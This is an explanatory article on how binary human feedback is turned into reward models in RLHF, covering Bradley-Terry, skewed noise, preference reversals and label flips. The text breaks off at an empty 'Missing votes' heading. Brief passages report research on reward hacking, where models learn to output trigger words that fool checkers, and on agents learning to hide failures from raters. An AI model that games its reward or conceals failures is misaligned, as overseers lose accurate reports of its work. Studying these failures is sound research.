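# Binary human judgments and the rewards learned from them: skewed noise, disagreement and distorted preference strength

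## From human judgments to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want but people can recognise it, as with a helpful answer, a faithful summary or a simulated robot's backflip. People judge samples of the output, a second model learns to predict those judgments as a numerical score, and further training pushes the system towards output that scores well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established this approach with simulated robots and Atari games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's flaws, described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

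Most of the judgments are binary. A person picks the better of two responses, or gives a single response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The score learned from these judgments is continuous, and its size affects training. The raters don't supply that size, so it comes from a statistical assumption about how people choose. Where the assumption fails, the score can misstate how far apart two responses are, or even which is better.

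### From an impression to a label

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One model's summary (A) mentions that this is his first ever date and that he will be cycling there. Another model's summary (B) says only that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. Suppose a rater reads the post and thinks A is better.

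The standard way to describe that impression is with a utility, a number that measures how good a response is for a person. The differences between utilities are meaningful, so an increase from 2 to 6 is four times as large an improvement as an increase from 2 to 3. Preference strength is the size of the difference in utility between A and B. Utility can vary between raters, and one rater can judge the same summary differently on different days. The average utility is the mean over that variation.

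Cardinal feedback records how much better one response is than another, while ordinal feedback records only which is better. Ordinal feedback is usually collected through comparisons, in which a rater picks one of two responses. A thumbs rating records whether a single response was good or bad. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists it among the most common ways of collecting feedback on models in everyday use.

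Even when raters give more than a binary judgment, little of the extra information reaches the training data. Christiano and colleagues let raters call two video clips equally good, which was recorded as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair was discarded. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal for training, as Lambert notes, so a strong preference for a response produced the same label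 as a slight one.

### Why developers chose comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average query, which kept the human time in each experiment between 30 minutes and five hours. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models. In early trials, people asked for an absolute score also struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

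An older study, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), also supported comparisons. It gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some workers entered numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and others picked the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into an order and counted mistakes (or, for two tasks with no right answer, disagreements between workers). Direct comparison was faster and had a lower error rate on every task, narrowly for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%) and by a wide margin for city distances (17% against 46%). However, these error rates concern only order, and one comparison carries a single bit of information. For estimating the underlying values, comparisons did better only where their noise was low enough to make up for the limited information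 in each one.

Scores also have drawbacks, and Casper and colleagues list poor calibration, greater mental effort and more inconsistency between annotators. The extra effort may depend on how the question is asked. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) had five labelers state how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labelers informally reported that each item took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

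### The Bradley-Terry model

The label "A over B" now has to become a number for A and a number for B. That is the job of the reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one score, the reward, for each response. Nearly all such models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form, with r for the reward:

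P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) leaves a function of the difference alone, P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equivalently, the log odds of choosing A equal the reward gap. Developers fit the rewards by minimising the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

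Suppose 100 raters compare the two summaries and 75 pick A. If the reward model gives A and B equal rewards, the average loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Widening the gap in favour of A lowers the loss on the 75 labels that agree and raises it on the 25 that do not. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when σ(gap) = 0.75, which means a gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. A gap of 3 would fit worse than no gap, with an average loss of 0.80, because the loss on the 25 dissenting labels would be so large. In practice a dataset usually holds only one comparison of each pair, so the network has to infer the 75% from similar pairs.

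Utility enters through one more constant. If raters choose according to their utilities u, the model reads

P(A over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B)))

where β is how sharply choices respond to utility differences. The fitted reward is then β times the utility, plus a constant. Choices alone cannot tell a β of 2 and utilities one unit apart from a β of 1 and utilities two units apart. They cannot fix the constant either: adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes no choice probability. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a text on deep learning theory, accordingly treats reward-model training as logistic regression on differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

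### Thurstone's noisy perceptions

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't explain why someone would choose A only 75% of the time, but an older model does. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that a person asked repeatedly about the same pair of handwriting specimens does not always give the same answer. He proposed that the perceived excellence of each specimen fluctuates. Each time, the observer in effect draws one value for A and one for B, and chooses the specimen with the higher value. Perceived excellence fluctuates more for ambiguous specimens than for clear ones.

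In the simplest version, Case V, the draws for each specimen are independent and follow normal curves with the same spread. A choice rate then translates into a distance. If A is chosen over B 75% of the time, A is about 0.95 standard deviations above B, where the standard deviation is that of a single specimen's draws. Bradley-Terry keeps the same structure but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one for the difference between the draws. The two models are hard to tell apart at moderate choice rates.

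When perceived utilities are drawn from normal distributions, the option with the higher average also wins more than half the comparisons, so a majority of votes is a safe guide to the better option. This can fail under skewed noise, where perceived utility has a longer tail on one side and its mean and median differ. Thurstone defined the psychological scale as whatever spacing of the specimens makes perceptions normal, rather than claiming to have discovered that they are. A developer who cares about utility cannot do the same, because stretching the scale to remove the skew would change the differences that utility is meant to express. For utilities, normality is therefore an assumption about people that may be false.

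### Why the size of a reward gap matters

Once the reward model exists, training adjusts the language model to earn a high reward while a penalty holds it near its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − λ × KL(new model, old model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the old one, and λ is the weight of the penalty (most of the machine-learning papers call it β). Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty: it stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the output close to what the reward model saw in its own training.

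This problem has an exact solution. For each response to a given prompt,

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one compares two responses, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/λ).

| Raters choosing A | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by, at λ = 1 | at λ = 0.5 | at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
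| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |

The sign of the reward gap determines which response becomes more likely relative to the other, and the odds change exponentially with the gap's size. Under a weak penalty, a modest error in the gap therefore becomes a very large error in the odds. Real training does not reach these figures exactly because, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens (2026)*, the algorithms in use only approximate this objective. The paper also notes that the objective covers training on automatically checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, since only the source of the reward changes.

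The same issue arises without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the language model's new and old probabilities, which let them train the model directly on comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), still assumes Bradley-Terry choices and still converts choice rates into reward gaps.

### Three things called noise

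When annotators choose one option 75% of the time, researchers tend to call all the remaining labels noise, a word that covers quite different situations.

Thurstone described varying perception. A single rater, asked many times, prefers A three-quarters of the time because different merits of the two summaries stand out at different moments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize much current practice in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but they accept that such a 75% rate can express a weak preference that one can measure and defensibly train on.

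Labels can also be mistaken, an error called a label flip. Every rater might prefer A while a quarter of the labels favor B, because raters misread a summary or clicked the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, however large the difference between the options. Half of the random answers are then wrong, so the same 75% implies a reward gap of ln 3.5, about 1.25, instead of 1.10.

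Raters may also have different preferences. Three-quarters might prefer A every time and the rest B every time, with nobody making a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The reward model has no data on who is judging, so it learns to give answers about these grants a low reward, which greatly harms the minority who need them. Disagreement is common in real data. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three well-known projects, and object that current techniques treat differences between evaluators as noise. In 1927, Thurstone already thought it safe to extend his law from one observer to a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices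 for or against particular features.

For this pair, Bradley-Terry returns the same gap of 1.10 in all three situations, even though the average utilities can be very different. If the dissenting labels are slips, A is better for everyone, but if they come from a minority with a lot at stake, B may have the higher average utility. Some labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues borrow the term non-attitude from survey research for an answer that a person gives only because the task requires one, and they point out that models of noisy choice cannot distinguish it from a weak but real preference.

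### Reversal and distorted strength

In a reversal, the response with the lower average utility gets the higher learned reward. In a small example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values A at 1. The same evaluator values B at 10 on 40% of occasions, but overlooks its value and scores it 0 on the other 60%. B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. With λ at 0.1, training on those comparisons would multiply the odds of A, the worse option, by 58.

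Preference strength is distorted when the learned rewards rank two responses correctly but the gap between them is the wrong size. The gap can be too wide. For example, raters may agree almost unanimously that a summary without a spelling error beats the same summary with one, simply because the error is easy to see. The gap can also be too narrow. If rater mistakes lower a true choice rate of 90% to 75%, the fitted gap halves from 2.20 to 1.10, and at λ = 0.5 training multiplies the odds of the better response by 9 instead of 81.

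## How skewed noise reverses the order of two options

Raters can reverse the order of two responses without clicking the wrong button or disagreeing about what is good. It is enough that their perception of one response varies and has a long tail on one side. To isolate the effect, take a single rater, or a pool of raters with the same tastes. (Differences in taste can also produce reversals, which voting theory explains.)

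### A reversal worked through

In the example from Casper and colleagues, A always looks worth 1, while B looks worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 4. A still wins 60% of comparisons, so its learned reward is higher than B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

If B looked worth 1,000 instead of 10 in its good cases, its average would rise to 400. The labels would stay the same, because raters already preferred B in those cases and a binary label can't record a stronger preference.

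| B's value in its good cases | B's average | A's average | A's share of wins | A's reward lead | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 60% | 0.41 | A |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 60% | 0.41 | B |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1 | 60% | 0.41 | B |

In the top row the learned order is correct, yet the labels are identical to those in the other two rows, so a developer who has only the labels can't tell whether a reversal has happened. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this with a simpler pair, in which A is always worth 0. In one case B is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability, so B is better on average. In the other B is worth 1 or −3 with equal probability, so A is better on average. Raters split evenly in both cases, so any fixed rule for turning comparisons into rewards must get one of them wrong, even with unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum extended the result to whole models, showing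 that no training method that uses only ordinal feedback can always select the best model available.

In the example above, collecting more comparisons makes a majority vote more likely to pick A, the wrong answer. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (Morinaga and Akimoto, 2024) studies algorithms that choose between candidate solutions by repeatedly comparing noisy measurements. Its bound on the error of a majority vote implies that 231 comparisons give A at least a 99% chance of winning.

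Dropping the Bradley-Terry model doesn't help either. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on how often one response beats another. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) criticises these methods for optimising only the expected result of a comparison, which ignores the tails, and proposes a risk-sensitive training objective. But if the data contain only wins and losses, training still can't distinguish a B worth 10 from a B worth 1,000.

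### The median of the difference

Let D be the perceived utility of A minus the perceived utility of B in a single comparison. The rater picks A when D is positive. Leaving ties aside,

A wins more than half of the comparisons when the median of D is above 0;

A has the higher average utility when the mean of D is above 0.

The second line holds because the mean of a difference is always the difference of the means. In the example, D is +1 in 60% of cases and −9 in the other 40%, so its median is +1 and its mean is −3. The sign of the median depends only on how many cases fall on each side of zero, whereas the sign of the mean also depends on how far from zero they are.

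Econometricians have studied this condition since Charles Manski's work in the 1970s and 1980s. *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* (Komarova, 2026) describes D as a fixed gap plus noise. If the median of the noise is zero, A wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when the gap favours A. If some other percentile of the noise is zero, the choice rate can still reveal the better option, but the threshold is no longer 50%.

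For example, suppose A always has the same value, while B's perceived utility follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has many small values and a long upper tail. B falls below its mean 63% of the time, so A is better on average only if it wins more than 63% of comparisons. If A is worth 0.8, it wins 55% of comparisons even though B is better on average. A developer who knew the shape of the noise could raise the threshold for preferring A from 50% to 63%, but binary labels for this pair aren't enough to determine that shape.

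Casper and colleagues describe the result of training on comparisons as a high median performance rather than a high average one. This is a good approximation, but the median of a difference is not always the difference of the medians. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, a paper on medical statistics, give an example with three options:

| Option | Possible values | Median | Mean |
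|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (40%) or 4 (60%) | 4 | 2.8 |
| Y | 2 (70%) or 5 (30%) | 2 | 2.9 |
| Z | always 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Y beats X in 58% of comparisons, although X's median is twice Y's. Z beats Y in 70%, and X beats Z in 60%, so the majorities form a circle. Averages can't form a circle, so at least one majority in any such circle must contradict the order of the averages. In this example, the majority for X over Z contradicts it. Demler and Demler found a circle with very narrow majorities in patients' survival times across four arms of a clinical trial with 25,371 participants.

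The median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean, so a majority can prefer the option with the lower average only if the average gap between the two options is no larger than the standard deviation of D. In the Casper example, the gap is 3 and the standard deviation is about 4.9. Even a large majority can prefer the option with the lower average. If A is always worth 1, and B is worth 1,000 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, A wins 99% of comparisons even though B's average is 10.

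### When skew does no harm

In the Casper example, only B is noisy. Its average utility is 4, and the noise adds 6 in 40% of cases and subtracts 4 in the other 60%, so B looks worth either 10 or 0. Suppose A, whose average is 1, has independent noise with the same distribution. A then looks worth 7 or −3, and it wins only when it looks worth 7 and B looks worth 0, which happens in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of comparisons. B wins the other 76%, so the order is correct again, even though the noise in both options is skewed.

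The skew cancels when the noise for both options comes independently from the same distribution. A's noise minus B's then has the same distribution as B's minus A's, so the difference is symmetric around zero and its median is zero. The majority therefore prefers the option with the higher average utility, however small its advantage.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in their Theorem 3.2 that the learned rewards rank options by their average utilities if the noise meets certain conditions. Each option's noise must have a mean of zero, and the noises must be independent and have the same distribution. The difference between two noises must also have some chance of falling just above zero, so that even a small advantage changes some of the votes. The proof works for any number of options because having a higher average than another option also helps in comparisons with all the remaining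 options.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from skewed noise by adding independent Gumbel noise to the utility of each response. The Gumbel distribution has a long upper tail, with a mean of about 0.58 and a median of about 0.37, but the difference between two Gumbel noise terms follows the symmetric logistic curve that Bradley-Terry assumes. The paper allows the noise to be larger for some prompts than for others, but both responses to a prompt share the same noise scale, so the response with the higher utility is still more likely to be preferred.

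The noises don't have to be independent when comparing a single pair of responses. Komarova notes that it is enough for them to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For instance, a rater's bad mood may lower their valuation of both responses by the same amount, in which case it cancels out of the difference.

Komarova also shows that limited attention can move the dividing line away from 50% even when the noises are exchangeable. Suppose a rater reads only the shorter response 20% of the time, and picks it whenever that happens. If the two responses are equally good, the shorter one wins that 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60% in total.

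### Differences in spread

Raters may agree closely about a plain answer and vary widely about an unusual one. If both noises are symmetric, this difference in spread does not reverse the majority. With independent normal noise,

P(A over B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two noises and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which passes through one half at zero. The spreads appear only in the denominator, so they can't change the sign. Demler and Demler prove the same for any two symmetric probability densities, even if one is normal and the other is not.

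The spread of the noise does change the size of the majority. If A is better by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of comparisons. If B's standard deviation is 5, A wins only 58%, and its lead in learned reward falls from 1.15 to 0.31. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) describes the same trade-off in econometrics. If an analyst assumes only that the noise has a median of zero, the spreads can be unequal and of unknown form, but the analyst learns only whether a choice probability is above or below one half.

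Symmetric noise can also produce a tie. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their own number, and the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. An option that averages 0.9 wins exactly half of its comparisons with one that is always worth 0.5. When a single reward model was fitted to comparisons among all the options, these ties became reversals, and the model scored the option with the lower average higher. This effect does not depend on skew.

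When noise is skewed, a difference in spread can reverse the order of a single pair. Suppose both options have exponential noise, shifted to have a mean of zero, but B's noise is three times as wide as A's. If their averages are equal, A wins 61.5% of comparisons. B's average can be higher by up to 0.78 standard deviations of A's noise, and B will still lose the majority.

### Where option-specific skew comes from

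When the noise on two options is independent, it can therefore reverse their order only if it has a different shape for each option. Rare, severe errors are one source of this difference, because a reward model may detect a confident style but not the errors that some confident answers contain. Suppose a medical chatbot can answer confidently or cautiously. In 95% of cases the confident answer is better by 1, because it is clearer. In the other 5% it contains a dangerous mistake and is worse by 50. On average the confident style is worse by 1.55, but it wins 95% of comparisons, so its learned reward is higher by ln 19, about 2.94, even if the raters catch every mistake.

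Whitfill and Slocum describe a similar problem across prompts. In their example, the better of two models is the one that performs well on a medical prompt where avoiding made-up claims is crucial, but a tally of wins doesn't show that this prompt matters more than the others. Training does trade prompts off against one another. In a DPO run they examined, the overall loss fell, but 27% of prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

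Raters can also overlook what makes a response good or bad. Saunders and colleagues (2022), cited by Casper and colleagues, found that people evaluating model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Suppose a summary reads slightly better than its rival, which adds 1 to its utility, but contains an error that subtracts 10. If 55% of raters miss the error, the flawed summary wins 55% of comparisons, even though its average perceived utility is 3.5 lower than its rival's and its real utility is 9 lower.

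Raters do better on some tasks. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a dataset in which researchers planted one to three factual errors in one of two long answers and avoided changing its style, so annotators had little stylistic reason to prefer the flawed answer. Leaving out ties, three annotators picked the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time on average. If they guessed whenever they missed the errors, they noticed them about 54% of the time. Had the flawed answers been more attractive in style, annotators could have chosen them in most of the remaining 46% of cases, leaving only a narrow majority for the accurate answers.

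Overlooked errors skew the noise and also lower or raise the average perceived utility. One reading of the Casper example is that B is really worth 10 every time but raters miss its value in 60% of cases, so its average perceived utility of 4 is too low. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what an AI system did, such as a log of the output from an agent working in a user's terminal. Training can teach the agent to hide failures, which leads raters to overrate its work. If raters are too sceptical of a short log, training can instead teach the agent to produce verbose output that they would rather not see. Asking these raters for numerical scores would not solve the problem, because their average score would be biased too.

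### When a high median is a good goal

One could argue that a developer should want a high median utility rather than a high average. The essay *Median utility rather than mean?* points out that someone who maximises the median will turn down Pascal's mugging, a demand for money now in exchange for a minuscule chance of an enormous reward, because that chance can dominate an average but doesn't affect the median. Similarly, a rater who reports a value of 1,000 may be exaggerating, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

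Some noise has such heavy tails that it has no finite mean. Morinaga and Akimoto show that averaging more measurements does not improve the estimated order of two options when the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, and makes the estimate worse when the tails are even heavier. Counting how often each option wins still recovers the order of the medians if the noise is symmetric.

People themselves sometimes seem to value gambles by the median prize. In the St. Petersburg gamble, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss, so the average prize is infinite. *The Mean, the Median, and the St. Petersburg Paradox* reports that subjects typically bid less than twice the smallest prize, as if they were valuing the median. Their bids also changed strongly when they could play the gamble repeatedly.

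Repetition weakens the case for learning from single comparisons. According to the essay, maximising the median over many decisions of similar size leads to much the same choices as maximising the mean. Suppose the rater in the Casper example judged responses in pairs, with each B turning out good or bad independently. Two A's are worth 2, and two B's are worth at least 10 unless both look worthless, so B wins 64% of the time. With batches of five it wins 92%. Raters usually compare single responses, which favours A, although a deployed model answers many requests, over which B would usually come out ahead.

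The direction of the tail determines whether the majority's choice is cautious. Choosing A over B in the Casper example is at least cautious, since it secures a value of 1 instead of gambling on 10. In the medical example, the same rule selects the confident style even though one answer in twenty contains a dangerous mistake. Similarly, wearing a seat belt is a slight nuisance on almost every trip and helps only in a rare crash, so the median outcome of a single trip is better without one. A developer who wants to be cautious needs a standard that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, such as a low percentile of utility. The median gives them no extra weight, so a response that is slightly better in 51% of cases and disastrous in the other 49% still wins the majority.

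## Thumbs-up ratings, wrong labels and missing votes

The median difference in perceived utility between two responses determines the outcome of a comparison, but a thumbs rating has no second response, so the rater has to judge the response against a personal standard of what is good enough. In the simplest model, the rater gives a thumbs-up when perceived utility is above a threshold t and a thumbs-down otherwise. A response's approval rate is then the share of occasions on which its perceived utility exceeds t.

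### The threshold decides the order

In the Casper example, A is always worth 1, while B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, so B is better on average.

| Threshold | Approval of A | Approval of B | Option with more approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 100% | tie |
| 0.5 | 100% | 40% | A |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | B |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | tie |

The options are the same in every row. Easily satisfied raters put them in the wrong order, while demanding raters get it right. With other numbers, demanding raters would get it wrong. If B's value in 10% of cases were 6 instead of 10, its average would fall to 0.6, below A's, but raters with a threshold of 5 would still favour B.

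Thumbs ratings can also put two options in the wrong order when perceptions of one vary more than perceptions of the other, even though direct comparisons still order them correctly. Suppose perceptions of both options are normally distributed, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for A, and an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 5 for B. B wins 58% of direct comparisons, so they correctly rank it higher. With a threshold of 0, however, 84% of raters approve of A and only 66% approve of B, because B falls below zero more often. The order is wrong for every threshold below 0.75. If the noise has the same distribution for both options, a higher average can only raise approval, so no threshold reverses the order, even if the noise is skewed.

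Variation in raters' thresholds can help. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and don't depend on which response raters see. A response that looks worth u then gets a thumbs-up from a fraction u/10 of them. Approval is 10% for A and 40% for B, proportional to their average utilities. This works only if the thresholds cover the whole range of utilities evenly, and a developer who sees only the ratings can't check that.

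### Flips at the same rate for every response

Now suppose some of the recorded ratings are wrong. Let p be the share of raters who really judge a response good. Good labels flip to bad at rate a, and bad labels flip to good at rate b. The observed approval consists of the good labels that survive and the bad labels that flip:

observed approval = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b)

The constant b is the same for both responses, so the difference between them is

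observed gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

If 10% of true approvals are recorded as disapprovals (a) and 20% of true disapprovals are recorded as approvals (b), true approval rates of 80% and 60% become 76% and 62%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Unequal error rates don't change the order as long as a + b is below 1. At 1, all responses get the same approval rate, and above 1 the order reverses.

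The same formula applies to automatic checkers, which reward a model for passing a test or matching a known answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses it to describe checkers that wrongly reject good answers and accept bad ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such errors affect training with a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. When 1 − a − b is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than with perfect labels. At zero the share drifts, and below zero it grows until bad answers dominate. The paper's experiments on Python programming, with a small language model and artificially flipped labels, showed the predicted change of direction at zero.

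The theory describes unlimited training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the experiments, where training was limited, flips also lowered the result. With 1 − a − b at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on which kind of error dominated, against 20.8 with clean labels. With a penalty, some of the loss remains however long training continues. If the reward is the approval rate and λ is 0.1, a true gap of 20 points multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4, while the shrunken gap of 14 points multiplies them by 4.1.

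### Flips that depend on the response

Suppose instead that only A's ratings contain errors. A still deserves 80% approval and B 60%, but 30% of the raters who like A give it a thumbs-down by mistake. A's observed approval falls to 56%, below B's 60%. If each response gets the same number of ratings, only 12% of all labels are wrong. The uniform flips in the earlier example corrupted 13% of labels and left the order intact, so the overall error rate doesn't show whether errors have changed the order.

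Rating errors can also raise a response's approval. If B contains a convincing mistake that leads 60% of the people who would otherwise disapprove to approve, its approval rises from 60% to 84%, above A's 80%.

Training makes errors of this second kind worse, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training, the model answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, it offered no advantage and the model didn't adopt it. In another study, a language model judge tended to approve of phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Human raters are harder to satisfy, but training rewards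 any feature that makes them approve of bad responses in the same way.

### Asymmetric flips in comparisons

In comparisons, the chance of a wrong label can depend on which response is shown first. A hurried rater might sometimes choose the first response when the second is better, but never the reverse. Suppose A should win 40% of comparisons with B, and raters wrongly choose the first response in 30% of the comparisons that the second should win. If A is always shown first, it wins 40% plus 30% of B's 60%, a total of 58%, and wrongly ranks above B. If A is always shown second, it wins only 28%. Showing each order half of the time gives A the average, 43%, so B correctly ranks higher.

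In general, if labels for the first response flip at rate a and labels for the second at rate b, random ordering gives

observed share for A = ½ + (1 − a − b)(p − ½)

where p is A's true share. This is the result that symmetric flips at a rate of (a + b)/2 would produce, and it stays on the correct side of one half as long as a + b is below 1.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a more general equivalence in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. The training loss depends only on the reward gap, so swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves it unchanged. The data can therefore be treated as if a random half of the pairs had been swapped this way. Suppose the first response is truly preferred in 80% of pairs and those labels are always right, while half of the labels for the other 20% are wrong. After the swaps, the truly preferred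 response is in each position half the time, and labels flip at a rate of 10% in both directions.

The proof assumes that both flip rates are below one half and depend only on the true label, not on the content of the responses. One of the paper's motivating examples breaks the second assumption, because the annotator always favours GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, whatever the quality. If GPT-4 gives the better answer to 80% of prompts, the overall flip rate is only 20%, but every label is wrong on the prompts where GPT-3.5 did better. Shuffling the answers changes their positions but doesn't remove the annotator's bias towards GPT-4.

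Once flips are symmetric, certain loss functions can ignore them. Let z be the reward gap in favour of the truly preferred response. A loss is symmetric if loss(z) + loss(−z) is always the same number K. With a flip rate of e, the average loss is

(1 − e) × loss(z) + e × loss(−z) = (1 − 2e) × loss(z) + eK

The second term is a constant, and the first is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number whenever e is below one half. The reward model with the lowest loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest loss on flipped ones. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), is symmetric, with K equal to 1. The usual logistic loss isn't symmetric. A mislabelled pair with a gap of 10 adds about 10 to the logistic loss but less than 1 to the sigmoid loss, so it affects the reward model much more under the logistic loss.

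With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the logistic loss would also recover the right order, because symmetric flips never turn a majority into a minority. Symmetric losses help when the model has to generalise from limited data. Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the logistic loss picked the larger digit in 58.3% of test pairs, and the one trained with the sigmoid loss did so in 68.8%. They also trained a three-billion-parameter language model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons made by GPT-4. At the same flip rate, its responses beat reference answers 60.7% of the time with the sigmoid loss and 55.5% with standard DPO. The sigmoid loss was already three points ahead without added flips, so robustness to flips explains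 only part of the difference.

Symmetric losses achieve this by discarding preference strength. The sigmoid loss is lowest when A's reward lead is as large as possible, whether 60% or 90% of raters prefer A. Nishimori and colleagues proved that a reward that ranks responses correctly is enough for training to improve on the starting model, though not to find the best one. They also assume that the truly better response wins most clean comparisons, so their method does not correct reversals caused by skewed noise.

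### Estimating a flip rate for each example

In practice, the error rate varies from pair to pair. Nishimori and colleagues note that annotators are more likely to mislabel a pair of similar responses than a pair of distinct ones. This narrows the reward gap more for similar responses than for distinct ones, but with random ordering it doesn't reverse any pair whose flip rate is below one half.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to estimate the flip rate e of each example. If the true probability of a label is p, the probability of observing it is

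(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Their method fits this formula in place of p. It predicts e from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the difference between their current rewards. When the estimated e exceeds one half, training favours the response labelled as worse.

Labels alone aren't enough to distinguish preferences from mistakes. A recorded majority of 70% for A could mean that 90% of raters prefer A and a quarter of the labels flip, or that only 10% prefer A and three-quarters of the labels flip. Xu and colleagues proved that their method recovers the clean preferences if the flip rates are correct, and that it finds the correct flip rates if the preferences are correct. In practice, they start with a warm-up period, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors.

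In a simulation with 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, a small model trained with the method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 54.1% for the best alternative. However, the researchers generated the flips with the same type of formula that the method fits, although they let the method use only the length features. Without added flips, the method was still more accurate than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its responses were no better, winning 66.9% of comparisons with the starting model's responses, against 67.0% for DPO.

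### Missing votes

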